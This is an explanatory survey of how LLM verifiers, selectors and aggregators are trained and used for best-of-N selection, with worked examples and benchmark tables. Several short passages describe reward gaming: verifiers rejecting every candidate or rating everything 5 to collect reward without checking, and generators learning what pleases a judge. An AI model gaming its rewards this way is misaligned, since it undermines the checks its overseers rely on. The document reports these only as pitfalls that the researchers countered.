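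Jung and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation), WebShop (a simulated online shop) and question answering that requires searching a document collection. In relative terms, ProVer's average performance was 9.9 percent higher than GRPO's for the 2-billion-parameter model and 7.1 percent higher for the 4-billion-parameter one. ProVer also had a higher average than a version of GRPO that used the same number of extra runs for ordinary training, so additional sampling alone does not explain the improvement. The method rewards good decisions in successful runs but does not single out the mistake in a failed one. It also needs an environment that the software can reset to an earlier state, which is easy in a simulated shop but often impossible on a live website.

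Liu (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, uses a general-purpose model as the judge. The method asks it one yes-or-no question about each step and adds the rescaled probability directly to the step's credit, without needing step labels or continuations. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it raised success over GRPO by more than 20 percentage points on ALFWorld and more than 10 on WebShop. It can also find useful steps in failed runs, so training can continue on tasks where every attempt in the group fails and GRPO alone would provide no learning signal. These results give reason to doubt that step credit always needs outcome tests, at least in short simulated tasks with small models. A longer run with a stronger generator would be a harder test, because the generator would have more opportunity to learn which outputs get a yes from the judge.

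## What changes when the verifier reasons or runs tests before judging?

Most of the verifiers described so far score a candidate in a single pass over the text, which leaves little room to redo a calculation. A generative verifier first works through the candidate in writing, recomputing what it can, and then gives its verdict. Some also run code. This extra work uses computation that could instead generate more candidates.

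### The probability of "Yes"

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) introduced GenRM, the design that most later work builds on. In its simplest version, the prompt contains a question, a candidate and the words "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to continue with the right word. The candidate's score is the probability the model gives to "Yes".

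In the fuller version, the model writes out its reasoning first, and the score is the probability of "Yes" after that reasoning. Because the software samples the reasoning, a second run can go differently, so the system can collect several verdicts on one candidate and average them:

score = (1/K) × Σ P("Yes" | question, candidate, reasoning k)

The GenRM experiments used K = 32 unless otherwise stated. Suppose a generative verifier judges candidate 4 from the coat problem, which answers 96 dollars, three times. Twice it checks the answer, finds that 96 × 0.8 × 1.2 is 92.16, not 96, and gives "Yes" probabilities of 0.02 and 0.05. The third time it accepts the claim that the two changes cancel, and gives 0.92. The average is 0.33, so one faulty check no longer decides the outcome.

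One of the paper's examples is a word problem in which two streaming services cost 10 dollars a month each. The candidate solution overlooked the word "each". A conventional verifier scored it 0.999, while the generative verifier calculated the expected price, found the mismatch and gave an average score of 0.0015.

For GSM8K, the candidates came from Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early Google model, and the verifier was based on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Selection raised the share of problems solved from 73 to 93.4 percent. On two word-manipulation tasks (sorting words and joining their last letters), a 2-billion-parameter verifier raised the share solved from 5 to 45.3 percent, nearly what a perfect selector would achieve. The verifier trained on GSM8K also raised accuracy on the much harder MATH problems from 28 to 44.6 percent.

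These figures overstate what the written reasoning contributes because they compare selection with no selection, and a conventional verifier achieves much of the same gain. On four sets of multiple-choice questions, from elementary mathematics to abstract algebra, the generative verifier beat the conventional one by 0.5 to 3.5 points, with larger gains on the harder sets. The version that answers "Yes" or "No" without reasoning did about as well as a conventional verifier, or slightly better, so the benefit seems to come mostly from the reasoning rather than from using a word as the score.

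### Where the training reasoning came from

Supervised learning needs example reasoning as well as labels. For the word-manipulation tasks, a program generated error-free explanations. For GSM8K, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues generated them with Gemini 1.0 Pro, the same model that had produced the candidates.

The researchers first asked the model to check each candidate and kept the explanations that ended in the correct verdict. Many of these explanations were poor, because a guess between "Yes" and "No" is right half the time. The researchers therefore also showed the model a reference solution that reached the right answer, which made errors in the candidate much easier to find. They left the reference out of the verifier's training examples, since it would not be available for a new question. Verifiers trained on these explanations did considerably better, and several explanations per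 candidate worked better than one, probably because the errors in any single explanation then mattered less.

The trained Gemma verifiers outperformed Gemini 1.0 Pro used as a judge without further training, although Gemini was the more capable model and had written the explanations they were trained on. But a verifier trained this way learns by imitating explanations, so it also picks up the habits and mistakes of the model that wrote them.

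### Rewarding the correct verdict

A verifier trained with reinforcement learning needs no examples to imitate. A program checks the verifier's verdict against the candidate's label, just as it would check a math answer against an answer key.

In *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin (2025) at ByteDance trained a reasoning model in this way with PPO, an older algorithm that GRPO simplifies. The reward was +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one. They used 16 candidate solutions to each of a large set of competition problems, and a program labelled each solution by comparing final answers.

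The choice of training candidates mattered a lot. If all 16 solutions to a problem are wrong, the verifier can earn full reward by recognising that the problem is hard and answering "incorrect" without reading the solution. If all 16 are correct, it can do the same by recognising an easy problem and answering "correct". Shi and Jin removed both kinds of problem, and a verifier trained without this filter fell further and further behind. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO with a similar match reward and put equal numbers of correct and wrong candidates in every training batch. Without this balance, a verifier could be right 90 percent of the time early in training by rejecting everything, because perhaps nine in ten candidates are wrong at that stage.

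Heimdall's accuracy at judging solutions to the 2024 AIME, a hard American high-school math competition, rose from 62.5 to 94.5 percent during training as its reasoning grew longer. A majority vote over 64 verdicts per solution raised it to 97.5 percent. Shi and Jin used the 2024 problems to decide which version of the model to keep, so the 2025 competition is a cleaner test. Voting brought accuracy to about 96 percent on the 2025 problems.

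More votes did not reduce the remaining errors. Averaging removes mistakes that vary from one piece of reasoning to the next, but a verifier that misreads a diagram the same way every time will be wrong in all 64 verdicts. The errors were also not concentrated in the hardest problems. On one problem that the generator solved 67 percent of the time, Heimdall misjudged 17 of the 64 solutions.

To choose an answer, Shi and Jin group the candidates by final answer and compute

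score(a) = r(a) − α ln(NM) / (N_a M + 1),

where r(a) is the share of favourable verdicts on answer a, N is the number of candidates, N_a is how many of them gave answer a, M is the number of verdicts per candidate, and α is a constant, set to 0.1. The second term penalises answers that rest on little evidence. Suppose the coat problem's eight candidates get one verdict each, and the verifier approves both candidates that say 100 and also the single one that says 92.16. Both answers then have a perfect approval rate, but their scores are 0.93 and 0.90, so the system returns 100. With many verdicts per candidate, the penalty almost disappears.

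On the 2025 AIME, a 32-billion-parameter generator solved 54.2 percent of problems in a single attempt, and majority voting levelled off at 70 percent. Selection with Heimdall reached 83.3 percent, using 256 candidates and 64 verdicts on each, or more than 16,000 verdicts per problem. A perfect selector would have reached 93.3 percent, or three more problems out of 30. Each of those three had only one correct candidate out of 256 and required spatial reasoning, a weakness of the model that Heimdall was built from.

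Heimdall also judged candidates from other generators correctly about 90 percent of the time, including those from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model. It correctly judged nine of ten attempted olympiad proofs, although its training had covered only problems with a final answer. That is encouraging, but ten proofs is a very small sample, and its one error was accepting a flawed proof.

The same method can work outside mathematics if labels are available. In *SCIGEN-VERIFIER*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to judge generated scientific images and catch errors such as a circuit drawn in series when the question required a parallel one. After supervised training, most of the model's mistakes came from overlooking evidence in the image. The first round of reinforcement learning therefore rewarded reasoning that covered a list of points to check, and the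 second rewarded agreement with the labels.

### A confident error and a hesitant one

A match reward treats every wrong verdict alike. A verifier that would accept a bad candidate every time and one that is nearly undecided lose the same amount when each says "Yes". Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, tried a reward that distinguishes them. Their "Explanatory Verifier", based on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, reads two candidates together and rates each from 0 to 10. The rating v becomes a probability p = 0.1 + 0.08v, and the reward for that rating is

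R = y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p),

where y is 1 for a correct candidate and 0 for a wrong one. This is the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed. Keeping p between 0.1 and 0.9 prevents the logarithm from running off to minus infinity. The reward for the pair is the sum of the two.

Suppose we sample four outputs in which the verifier rates candidate 4, which is wrong. For the match reward, a rating above 5 counts as a verdict of "correct". The table applies GRPO's formula to both rewards.

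| Rating | Match reward | Advantage | Cross-entropy reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (confident error) | 0 | −1.00 | −2.30 | −1.64 |
| 6 (hesitant error) | 0 | −1.00 | −0.87 | +0.11 |
| 4 | 1 | +1.00 | −0.54 | +0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | +1.00 | −0.11 | +1.03 |

With the match reward, training discourages the two errors equally, whereas with cross-entropy it discourages mainly the confident error and even slightly encourages the hesitant one, because the hesitant one scores above the group's average.

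The two rewards also train the verifier to behave differently over many candidates. Suppose that 60 percent of the candidates that look a certain way to the verifier are correct. Under the match reward, always saying "Yes" gives an average reward of 0.6 and always saying "No" gives 0.4, so training pushes the probability of "Yes" toward 1. Under cross-entropy, the average reward is highest at p = 0.6, a rating of about 6. A score is calibrated if candidates that get 0.6 are correct 60 percent of the time. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) uses the term "strictly proper" for scoring rules like cross-entropy, where only reporting the true probability gives the best expected value.

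Squared error is also strictly proper. Garg and colleagues write that they avoided it because it often pushes ratings to the extremes. In theory both rules have the same optimum, so any difference must arise during training, perhaps because squared error penalises confident mistakes much less.

A small change to the match reward can also correct the overconfidence. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a method that subtracts the probability the model gave to the verdict it chose. If c_a is 1 when verdict a is right and 0 otherwise, and p_a is that verdict's probability, the reward is c_a − p_a. Take the same candidates, 60 percent of them correct, and a verifier that says "Yes" with probability 0.9. Its "Yes" verdicts earn 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 on average and its rare "No" verdicts earn 0.4 − 0.1 = +0.3, so training lowers the probability of "Yes" until it reaches 0.6, where both average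 zero. The average update is exactly

E[(c_a − p_a) ∇ log p_a] = −½ ∇ Σ (p_a − c_a)²,

where ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which training changes the model. In other words, it is half the update that would come from minimising squared error directly. The paper itself trains on the direct loss, because with a known label this reaches the same optimum without the noise of sampling. The same argument applies to any verifier that gives a score without reasoning first.

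Calibration makes little difference to plain best-of-N, which uses only the ranking. *SWE-RM* (2025) compares two coding-agent verifiers that select about equally well, although one is three times better calibrated. Calibration matters if the scores later serve as rewards for training a generator, because a score of 0.9 is too high a reward for work that is right 60 percent of the time. It also matters when the verifier decides whether to stop.

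Garg and colleagues used their verifier to decide whether to generate more candidates. The system starts with two and generates more only if the verifier judges both wrong. Compared with majority voting, this was more accurate when the limit on candidates was low and about equally accurate when it was high, and it used up to three times fewer tokens. The trained verifier could often detect that two identical answers were both wrong, which a vote can't do. Before training, the same model rated almost everything highly.

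The cross-entropy reward has its own weakness, because a verifier that can't tell good programs from bad ones scores best by rating them all 5. A constant 5 earns −0.69 each time, while guessing between 0 and 10 earns −1.20 on average. When Garg and colleagues added coding problems, the ratings bunched around 5. The team then doubled the length allowed for reasoning, removed the hardest problems and added a term to the training objective that encourages varied outputs.

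### Does learning to check also teach solving?

Since the generator and verifier are often the same kind of model, training for one job might help with the other. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested this in both directions with three Qwen2.5 models from 2024. They trained one copy of each model only to solve mathematics problems, another only to judge its own solutions, and a third by alternating between the two tasks. The first three columns of numbers show average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, and the last three show how often the model correctly judged solutions written by a different model.

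| Model size | Solving, after training to solve | Solving, after training to judge | Solving, after alternating | Judging, untrained | Judging, after training to solve | Judging, after training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2 | 21.7 | 22.7 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion | 28.5 | 29.5 | 29.4 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion | 38.9 | 38.4 | 40.3 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

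Surprisingly, a model rewarded only for its verdicts solved problems about as well as one rewarded for solving them. Its solutions were also shorter, and at 7 billion parameters it used about a quarter as many tokens as the solve-trained model. When the researchers gave it partly worked solutions with planted mistakes, it recovered more often than the other model. Their explanation is that a model that can recognise its own errors spends less text on needless rechecking.

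However, the averages hide some losses. On the 2025 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 11.7 percent of problems after training to judge and 18.1 percent after training to solve. The paper also concludes that learning to solve does not teach judging. This holds for the two smaller models, but training to solve improved the largest model's judging by 4.4 points, almost as much as the 5.0 points from training to judge. If that trend continues with size, the asymmetry may be mostly a feature of small models, but the experiments do not go beyond 7 billion parameters.

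Other results are mixed but mostly favourable. In GenRM, including correct solutions in the training data improved the verifiers, though including too many hurt, and training on verification improved the same model's solutions. The Explanatory Verifier solved AIME problems about as well as the Qwen3 model it started from. In a coding experiment, *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained one model both to write programs and to compare pairs of them. The model's single-attempt accuracy was up to 8.7 percent higher than after ordinary reinforcement learning. Overall, combining training to solve with training to verify looks better than replacing one with the other.

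### Verifiers that run code

A verifier that does arithmetic in words can get it wrong. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lets the verifier run Python while it checks a mathematics solution. In one role, the verifier follows the solution forward and tests each step. In the other, it starts from the final answer and checks it against the conditions in the question, as with 96 × 0.8 × 1.2 above. A 4-billion-parameter model learned first from about 15,000 worked examples, then through reinforcement learning on another 50,000, with rewards of +1 and −1.

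This verifier was right 79.0 percent of the time when choosing among 128 candidates on the 500-problem subset of MATH. A reasoning model of the same size without the training or the tools was right 72.4 percent of the time, and a 7-billion-parameter step-level verifier from Qwen 70.2 percent. A conventional reward model with 70 billion parameters scored only 55.4 percent, but it is a weak baseline because such models usually learn from preference rankings rather than correctness labels. On the easier GSM8K problems, the step-level verifier scored 95.4 percent and this verifier 93.3 percent.

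When the outputs are programs, a verifier can rely more on running them. Writing a full test requires knowing the correct output, which in competitive programming can be as hard as solving the problem. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that avoids this difficulty by writing only the inputs. It runs every candidate program on each input and groups the programs by their output. Each program in the largest group gets one vote, and the system selects the program with the most votes across all inputs.

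Most inputs don't help rank the candidate programs. If eight programs all print 17, each gets a vote and the ranking stays the same. An unusual input on which five print 17 and three print 12 separates them. To find such inputs, the verifier reads the problem and two candidate programs, runs the programs, examines what they do, and writes a small program that generates an input. The reward is 1 if the two candidates give different outputs, 0 if they agree, and −1 if the input breaks the rules of the problem. This reward requires no answer key, although the team used test results to build the training pairs.

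The 30-billion-parameter verifier was first trained to imitate about 60,000 successful sessions by a 235-billion-parameter model, and then trained with GRPO. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by choosing among 64 programs written by an untrained 30-billion-parameter model. Both selection methods used 512 inputs.

| Benchmark | Random choice | Randomly generated inputs | Trained verifier's inputs |
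|---|---|---|---|
| USACO | 62.8 | 70.2 | 74.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 66.2 | 70.4 | 73.7 |
| OJBench | 28.9 | 34.1 | 34.9 |
| ICPC-Eval | 16.6 | 22.2 | 25.8 |
| CodeForces | 33.2 | 40.1 | 46.4 |

A conventional reward model that scored the programs without running them did barely better than random choice and sometimes worse. Training also mattered more than size. With 64 inputs, the trained verifier reached 47.3 percent on OJBench when selecting among programs written by the 235-billion-parameter model. The 235-billion-parameter model itself, used as the verifier without being trained for that role, reached 43.2 percent.

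The trained verifier compares less favourably with random inputs when compute is taken into account. Both methods get the same number of inputs in the comparison, but the verifier needs a separate session of reasoning and execution for each input, whereas one randomised program can produce many inputs with very little compute. The verifier also finds only the inputs on which programs disagree. A vote still selects the output, so a mistake that most of the candidates share will win.

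The verifier can also expose errors in a benchmark. In one case, two programs passed all of a benchmark's tests but printed different answers, 159 and 167, on an input the verifier wrote. The program that printed 167 had broken a rule that the official tests didn't check.

### Checking an agent's next action

A coding agent may take 40 or 50 actions to fix one bug, such as opening files, editing them and running tests. Choosing among finished attempts requires running every attempt to the end. A verifier can instead check individual actions before the agent carries them out, but checking every action also takes a lot of compute.

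In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to score each action as an agent proposes it. If the score is above a threshold, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the agent proposes alternatives, the verifier scores them all, and the agent takes the highest-scoring one. The training scores came from GPT-5.6, which saw what each action did when the researchers replayed it, so the verifier learned to predict a stronger model's ratings rather than ground truth.

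The results below are for an agent based on MiniMax-M2.7, tested on the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Costs are relative to the agent on its own, which has a cost of 1.00.

| Method | Bugs fixed, % | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 75.47 | 1.00 |
| Agent's own model picks one of three finished attempts | 75.85 | 3.50 |
| Agent's own model checks every action | 75.27 | 3.35 |
| Small verifier, untrained, checks selected actions | 76.93 | 1.20 |
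| Small verifier, trained, checks selected actions | 77.20 | 1.09 |
| Perfect choice among three finished attempts | 82.20 | 3.00 |

The trained verifier triggered requests for alternatives on only 3.4 percent of actions. It raised the success rate of a second agent, based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 72.60 to 74.27 percent at 1.13 times the cost, although the verifier's training data included no actions from that model.

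The 1.7-point gain amounts to about nine bugs, and repeated runs varied by roughly a point, so the improvement is probably real but small. Most of it also appeared with the untrained verifier. Training mainly reduced how often the verifier requested alternatives, from 12.6 to 3.4 percent of actions. The cost figures exclude the small verifier because it runs on local hardware, so the true overhead is somewhat higher.

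More checking did not help in a test on 202 of the bugs, where one trained version fixed 72.3 percent when it intervened on about one action in 200 and 67.2 percent when it intervened on every action. Zou and colleagues suggest this was because the verifier learned from sets of very different actions, while an agent's own alternatives often differ only slightly.

### More candidates or more verdicts?

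Papers on generative verifiers often compare selection methods at the same number of candidates. GenRM, for example, matched a conventional verifier on MATH with 6.4 times fewer candidates. That comparison leaves out the compute used to write the verdicts, which can be longer than the solutions.

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, counted both. If the same model writes S candidates and V verdicts on each, and a verdict is λ times as long as a candidate, the cost in units of one candidate is

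C = S(1 + λV).

Each verdict from the fine-tuned verifier took twice as much compute as generating a candidate (λ = 2). Generating 16 candidates and judging each one four times therefore takes as much compute as generating 16 × (1 + 4 × 2) = 144 candidates, so the fair comparison is with a majority vote over 144 candidates.

Voting did better at small compute budgets. With Llama-3.1-8B on 128 MATH problems, the generative verifier needed eight times as much computation to match the vote. Its best result was 3.8 percent better than the vote's best, but took 128 times as much computation. The vote stopped improving at around 128 candidates, and only beyond that point was the verifier a better use of computation. The verifier helped most on hard problems, with relative gains of up to 30 percent, as one would expect where the correct answer is in the minority.

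Better models narrowed the gap between the verifier and the vote. Fine-tuning the verifier reduced the computation needed for a given accuracy by a factor of up to 16. With QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from early 2025, the verifier matched the vote using four times as much computation and beat it by 2.5 percent using 16 times as much.

Once the budget is large enough for verdicts to be worthwhile, it still has to cover both. Singhi and colleagues tried many combinations and fitted the best ones with power laws:

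S ∝ C^0.57 and V ∝ C^0.39.

With ten times the budget, the best plan has about 3.7 times as many candidates and 2.5 times as many verdicts on each. Extra verdicts can't raise coverage, so the number of candidates should grow faster than the number of verdicts per candidate. Shi and Jin reached the same conclusion with Heimdall.

These exponents come from small models and from systems that use the same amount of compute on every question. The Explanatory Verifier's token savings show that a system can do better by stopping early on easy questions. The comparison with voting also assumes that a program can tell whether final answers match. For proofs and long pieces of code, you can't simply count identical answers, so a verifier may be worth using at much smaller compute budgets.

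## How is reinforcement learning used to train a model that compares candidates?

A verifier that scores candidates one at a time can give two contradictory answers the same high score. A selector that reads several candidates together can find the step where they diverge and check it. For the coat problem, it would only need to test which starting price, 96 or 100 dollars, becomes 96 dollars after a 20 percent cut and a 20 percent rise. Reinforcement learning trains the selector with a reward of 1 for a correct pick and 0 for a wrong one.

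### Asking for the number of the best candidate

*GenSelect* (Toshniwal, Sorokin et al., 2025) showed that strong reasoning models can compare candidates without special training. The model receives a problem and a numbered list of candidate solutions, with instructions to analyse them and end with the number of the best one. QwQ-32B generated 64 candidates for each of 256 competition mathematics problems, then acted as the selector. It chose a correct solution on 72.1 percent of problems, against 68.4 percent for a majority vote and 69.1 percent when the same model scored each solution separately. Running the selection eight times and voting on the results gave 73.4 percent. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct candidate, was 85.2 percent, so a better selector could have scored much higher.

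They also asked whether the selection calls would be better used to generate more candidates. With QwQ, N candidates and N selection runs beat a vote over 2N candidates at every size they tried. With the stronger DeepSeek-R1-0528, the vote was slightly ahead at N = 4, by 82.8 to 82.4 percent, but selection won at N = 16, by 87.1 to 84.4. These results are more favourable than those of Singhi and colleagues, who found that voting wins at small budgets. The difference is probably because one selection run covers many candidates, while a verdict covers only one. However, this comparison counts calls rather than tokens, and selection prompts are long.

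### Training a small selector

Small models are much worse at this. When Qwen3-1.7B chose among eight of its own solutions to each 2025 AIME problem, it was right 38.3 percent of the time, hardly better than the 37.9 percent for a single sample. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach the model to select.

They started from 37,000 mathematics problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved less than half the time. For each problem, they assembled up to four sets, each containing 2 to 16 of the model's solutions, and a checker labelled every solution correct or incorrect based on its final answer. Each set had to contain at least one correct solution so that a reward was possible, and at most half could be correct so that careless choices would not usually be rewarded. They discarded prompts longer than 16,000 tokens.

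The eight coat candidates would qualify as a training set, because two of them are correct. Suppose the selector generates four outputs, choosing candidates 2, 4, 4 and 7. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1, which GRPO converts to advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then makes the reasoning that led to candidates 2 and 7 more likely and the reasoning that led to candidate 4 less likely. The actual training used 16 outputs per set for mathematics and eight for code. Even a random choice is sometimes right, so the selector can earn rewards from the start of training.

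The training algorithm was DAPO, a variant of GRPO. *AdaKP* (2026), which uses DAPO to train a model that solves mathematics problems, lists four changes:

- DAPO replaces groups in which every output gets the same reward, because those teach the model nothing. For a selector, these are sets on which all 16 outputs choose correctly or all choose wrongly.
- It averages the loss over all the tokens in a group. GRPO averages within each output first, so a token in a 10,000-token output gets a tenth of the weight of one in a 1,000-token output.
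- It lets the probability of a token rise further in one round of training. GRPO typically stops pushing once a token is 1.2 times as likely as it was when the model wrote the output. *AdaKP* sets that limit at 1.26, which gives unusual but successful choices more room to grow.
- It drops the penalty that GRPO normally applies when the model drifts away from its starting point.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved by choosing among eight solutions from Qwen3-1.7B. HMMT is the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament.

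| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 45.4 | 37.9 | 25.0 | 33.5 |
| Majority vote | 63.3 | 52.6 | 25.0 | n/a |
| Untrained 1.7B selector | 48.8 | 38.3 | 26.7 | 34.7 |
| Untrained 8B selector | 65.8 | 55.4 | 38.8 | 41.2 |
| 1.7B selector trained on mathematics | 65.0 | 54.2 | 36.3 | 36.5 |
| 1.7B selector trained on code | 57.1 | 44.6 | 26.3 | 36.8 |
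| Coverage | 70.0 | 60.0 | 53.3 | 45.6 |

After training, the small selector scored close to an untrained model almost five times its size. On the 2025 AIME, the trained selector recovered about three quarters of the gap between single-sample accuracy and coverage. However, voting scored less than two points lower on both AIME sets, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The selector's advantage over voting is clear only on HMMT, where voting did no better than a single sample. Each of these competition sets has 30 problems, and the coverage figures suggest that each problem had one pool of eight solutions, so one or two problems can change these comparisons.

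The selector also worked on candidates from stronger generators, despite training only on solutions from the 1.7-billion-parameter model. With candidates from Qwen3-8B, it scored 78.3 percent on the 2025 AIME, compared with 76.7 for the vote, and 56.3 percent on HMMT, compared with 50.0 for the vote and almost equal to the coverage of 56.7. Toshniwal and colleagues conclude that it learned a transferable ability to recognize good solutions. But training helped less as the generator improved. On the 2025 AIME, the trained selector beat the untrained one by 15.8 points with candidates from the 1.7B model, 9.6 with the 4B model and 5.4 with the 8B model.

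Results on code were weaker. Training on code raised accuracy from 34.7 to only 36.8 percent, below the 39.7 percent of an untrained 4-billion-parameter selector. The researchers attribute this partly to the labels, which come from unit tests that pass some faulty programs and fail some good ones, and partly to the need to consider more things when comparing programs, such as edge cases and running time. The selector trained on mathematics did almost as well on code as the one trained on code, so the code data may have taught little that was specific to code, which gives some support to the first explanation. The selector was probably also limited because it only reads the programs. Ma and colleagues' system for competitive programming, which runs the candidates on chosen inputs, gained considerably more from selection.

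### Writing a new answer instead of choosing one

An aggregator reads the candidates and writes its own solution, so it can succeed even when every candidate is wrong. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained an aggregator called AggLM, also starting from Qwen3-1.7B. They prompted it to write a corrected, complete solution and told it that "any, all, or none" of the candidates may be correct. The reward is 1 if the final answer matches the answer key.

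In one example, all eight candidates were wrong. The task was to find the area of a region in the form a√b and then give a + b. The candidates' answers included 15, 28 and 508. The aggregator calculated the area as 507√3. Its reasoning considered switching to 508 because a candidate had given that answer, but it returned the correct answer, 507 + 3 = 510.

The researchers sampled 128 solutions to each of about 40,000 problems, divided them into sets of eight, and trained the model with GRPO on about 446,000 sets. The table shows results in percent for candidates from a model of the same size and from a larger model.

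| Method | 1.7B candidates, AIME 2025 | 1.7B candidates, HMMT 2025 | 8B candidates, AIME 2025 | 8B candidates, HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 35.7 | 22.8 | 69.3 | 46.0 |
| Majority vote | 45.9 | 26.7 | 78.7 | 56.4 |
| Best-of-8 with a 72B reward model | 40.4 | 22.0 | 69.6 | 46.2 |
| Untrained aggregator | 44.9 | 27.9 | 76.7 | 57.6 |
| AggLM | 50.0 | 32.1 | 79.7 | 60.7 |
| Coverage | 61.4 | 44.3 | 83.5 | 65.5 |

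These averages cover 16 sets of eight candidates per problem, so they are less noisy than results from a single set. AggLM improved most on voting when the candidates were split among many answers, and did about as well as voting when most candidates agreed.

Training the generator on the same problems raised its score on the 2025 AIME by only 1.5 points, so the extra data doesn't explain the improvement. A single model trained to both solve and aggregate scored 49.4 percent, nearly as high as AggLM. Aggregation took about 3,200 generated tokens per answer, compared with 10,600 for a new solution.

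Weak candidates may hold an aggregator back. In one test, the candidates came from Qwen3-1.7B with its reasoning mode switched off. AggLM scored 17.0 percent on the 2024 HMMT, above the coverage of 16.1 percent, so it must have produced some correct answers that were not among the candidates. But the original Qwen3-1.7B, with reasoning switched on and no candidates to read, solved 22.4 percent in a single attempt. AggLM may have scored lower because it corrects what it reads instead of thinking for longer about the problem.

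### Why the mix of easy and hard sets matters

Zhao and colleagues call a set of candidates hard if its most common answer is wrong and easy otherwise. They kept all the hard sets and varied how many easy ones they added.

| Easy sets, as % of the number of hard sets | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.1 | 28.7 |
| 5 | 48.7 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 49.6 | 32.3 |
| 20 | 49.1 | 31.2 |
| 50 | 50.0 | 32.1 |
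| 270 (all of them) | 46.7 | 28.9 |
| No training | 44.9 | 27.9 |

With every easy set included, 270 of every 370 sets have a correct majority. An aggregator that copies the most common answer would earn a reward 73 percent of the time, so the reward would do little to train it to check answers. Many groups would also consist entirely of correct outputs and provide no training signal.

Rewards are rare when training uses only hard sets, because many of these sets contain no correct candidate. If all eight outputs in a group fail, GRPO again provides no learning signal. The aggregator may also learn to reject the most common answer, since that answer is always wrong in this data, even though it is often right on new questions.

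Proportions from 5 to 50 percent worked about equally well, so developers don't need to tune the mix precisely. They can also save computation by using fewer sets per problem. Using two instead of 16 lowered the score on the 2025 AIME only from 50.0 to 49.7 percent.

### Why selection is easier to train than synthesis

A selector can only return one of the candidates in its prompt, so a developer can check them all once before training starts and store the labels. Computing a reward then only requires looking up the label. An aggregator writes a new output each time, so a checker has to judge every one.

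This makes little difference for mathematics, because comparing two final answers takes almost no time, but it matters more for code. An aggregator trained with batches of 128 sets and eight outputs per set, as in the code training by Toshniwal and colleagues, would produce 1,024 new programs to test at every update. For an agent that edits a large project, each test might require building the project and running its full test suite. Stored labels also give the developer time to use a slow checker or have people review doubtful cases.

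The drawback is that a selector's accuracy can never exceed coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct candidate. How much this matters depends on how often an aggregator produces an answer that is not among the candidates. Toshniwal and colleagues cite earlier work by others which found that synthesised answers often copy one of the inputs.

Synthesis can also lose correct answers that were already in the pool. Singh and colleagues studied a method that repeatedly merges small groups of candidates into new ones. On programming problems, the pool's coverage fell with each round because merging discarded or damaged correct programs in the minority. They found that merging can work together with comparison. On the 2025 AIME, they compared the candidates every second round and kept only the better half for further merging. This reached 93.3 percent before merging alone came close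 to that level.

### Comparing two at a time

The selector can also compare candidates in pairs. This helps because a model that scores candidates separately often gives nearly all of them a high score. In one example from Singh and colleagues, a model gave 12 of 16 programs the maximum score of 10 and then selected one that was too slow. When it compared the programs in pairs, it selected a faster one that was correct.

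Comparing every pair among 16 candidates takes 120 comparisons. Singh and colleagues reduced this with a method based on Swiss tournaments, which chess organisers use to match players with similar records. Each candidate first meets a few opponents. Later comparisons go to candidates with similar results, where the order is least certain. In each comparison the model rates both candidates from 1 to 10, and a larger difference counts for more:

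w_ij = max(|r_i − r_j| / 9, τ) and μ_i = Σ w_ij v_ij / Σ w_ij.

Here r_i and r_j are the two ratings, and v_ij is 1 if candidate i wins, 0.5 if it ties and 0 if it loses. The small constant τ gives ties some weight, and μ_i is the candidate's final score. Suppose a candidate beats one opponent by 9 to 3 and loses to another by 5 to 6. The win has a weight of 0.67 and the loss 0.11, so the candidate's score is 0.86, although it won only half its comparisons.

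With gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, this method solved 73.3 percent of the problems in the programming benchmark CodeContests, compared with 66.1 percent when candidates were scored separately. It also helped choose among eight fixes that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for each of 300 real software bugs. The first fix worked for 26.3 percent of the bugs, the fix with the highest separate score for 28.3 percent, and the tournament's winner for 33.3 percent. The model judging the fixes saw only the bug report and the proposed changes, and ran no code. On LiveCodeBench, with 48 comparisons among 16 candidates, the method reached 76.3 percent, while the same number of random pairings reached 72.5 percent.

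A knockout tournament needs even fewer comparisons, only n − 1 for n candidates, but a single wrong decision can eliminate a correct candidate. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) report that their judges preferred the correct solution in 78 to 92 percent of matches between a correct and a wrong one. If only one of eight candidates is correct, it has to win three matches in a row. At those rates, it does so between 48 and 79 percent of the time if errors are independent. A correct candidate is much more likely to win the tournament when several candidates are correct.

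Judges also tend to favour a candidate because of its position in the prompt. Guan and Du therefore run each comparison in both orders and pick a candidate at random if the verdicts conflict.

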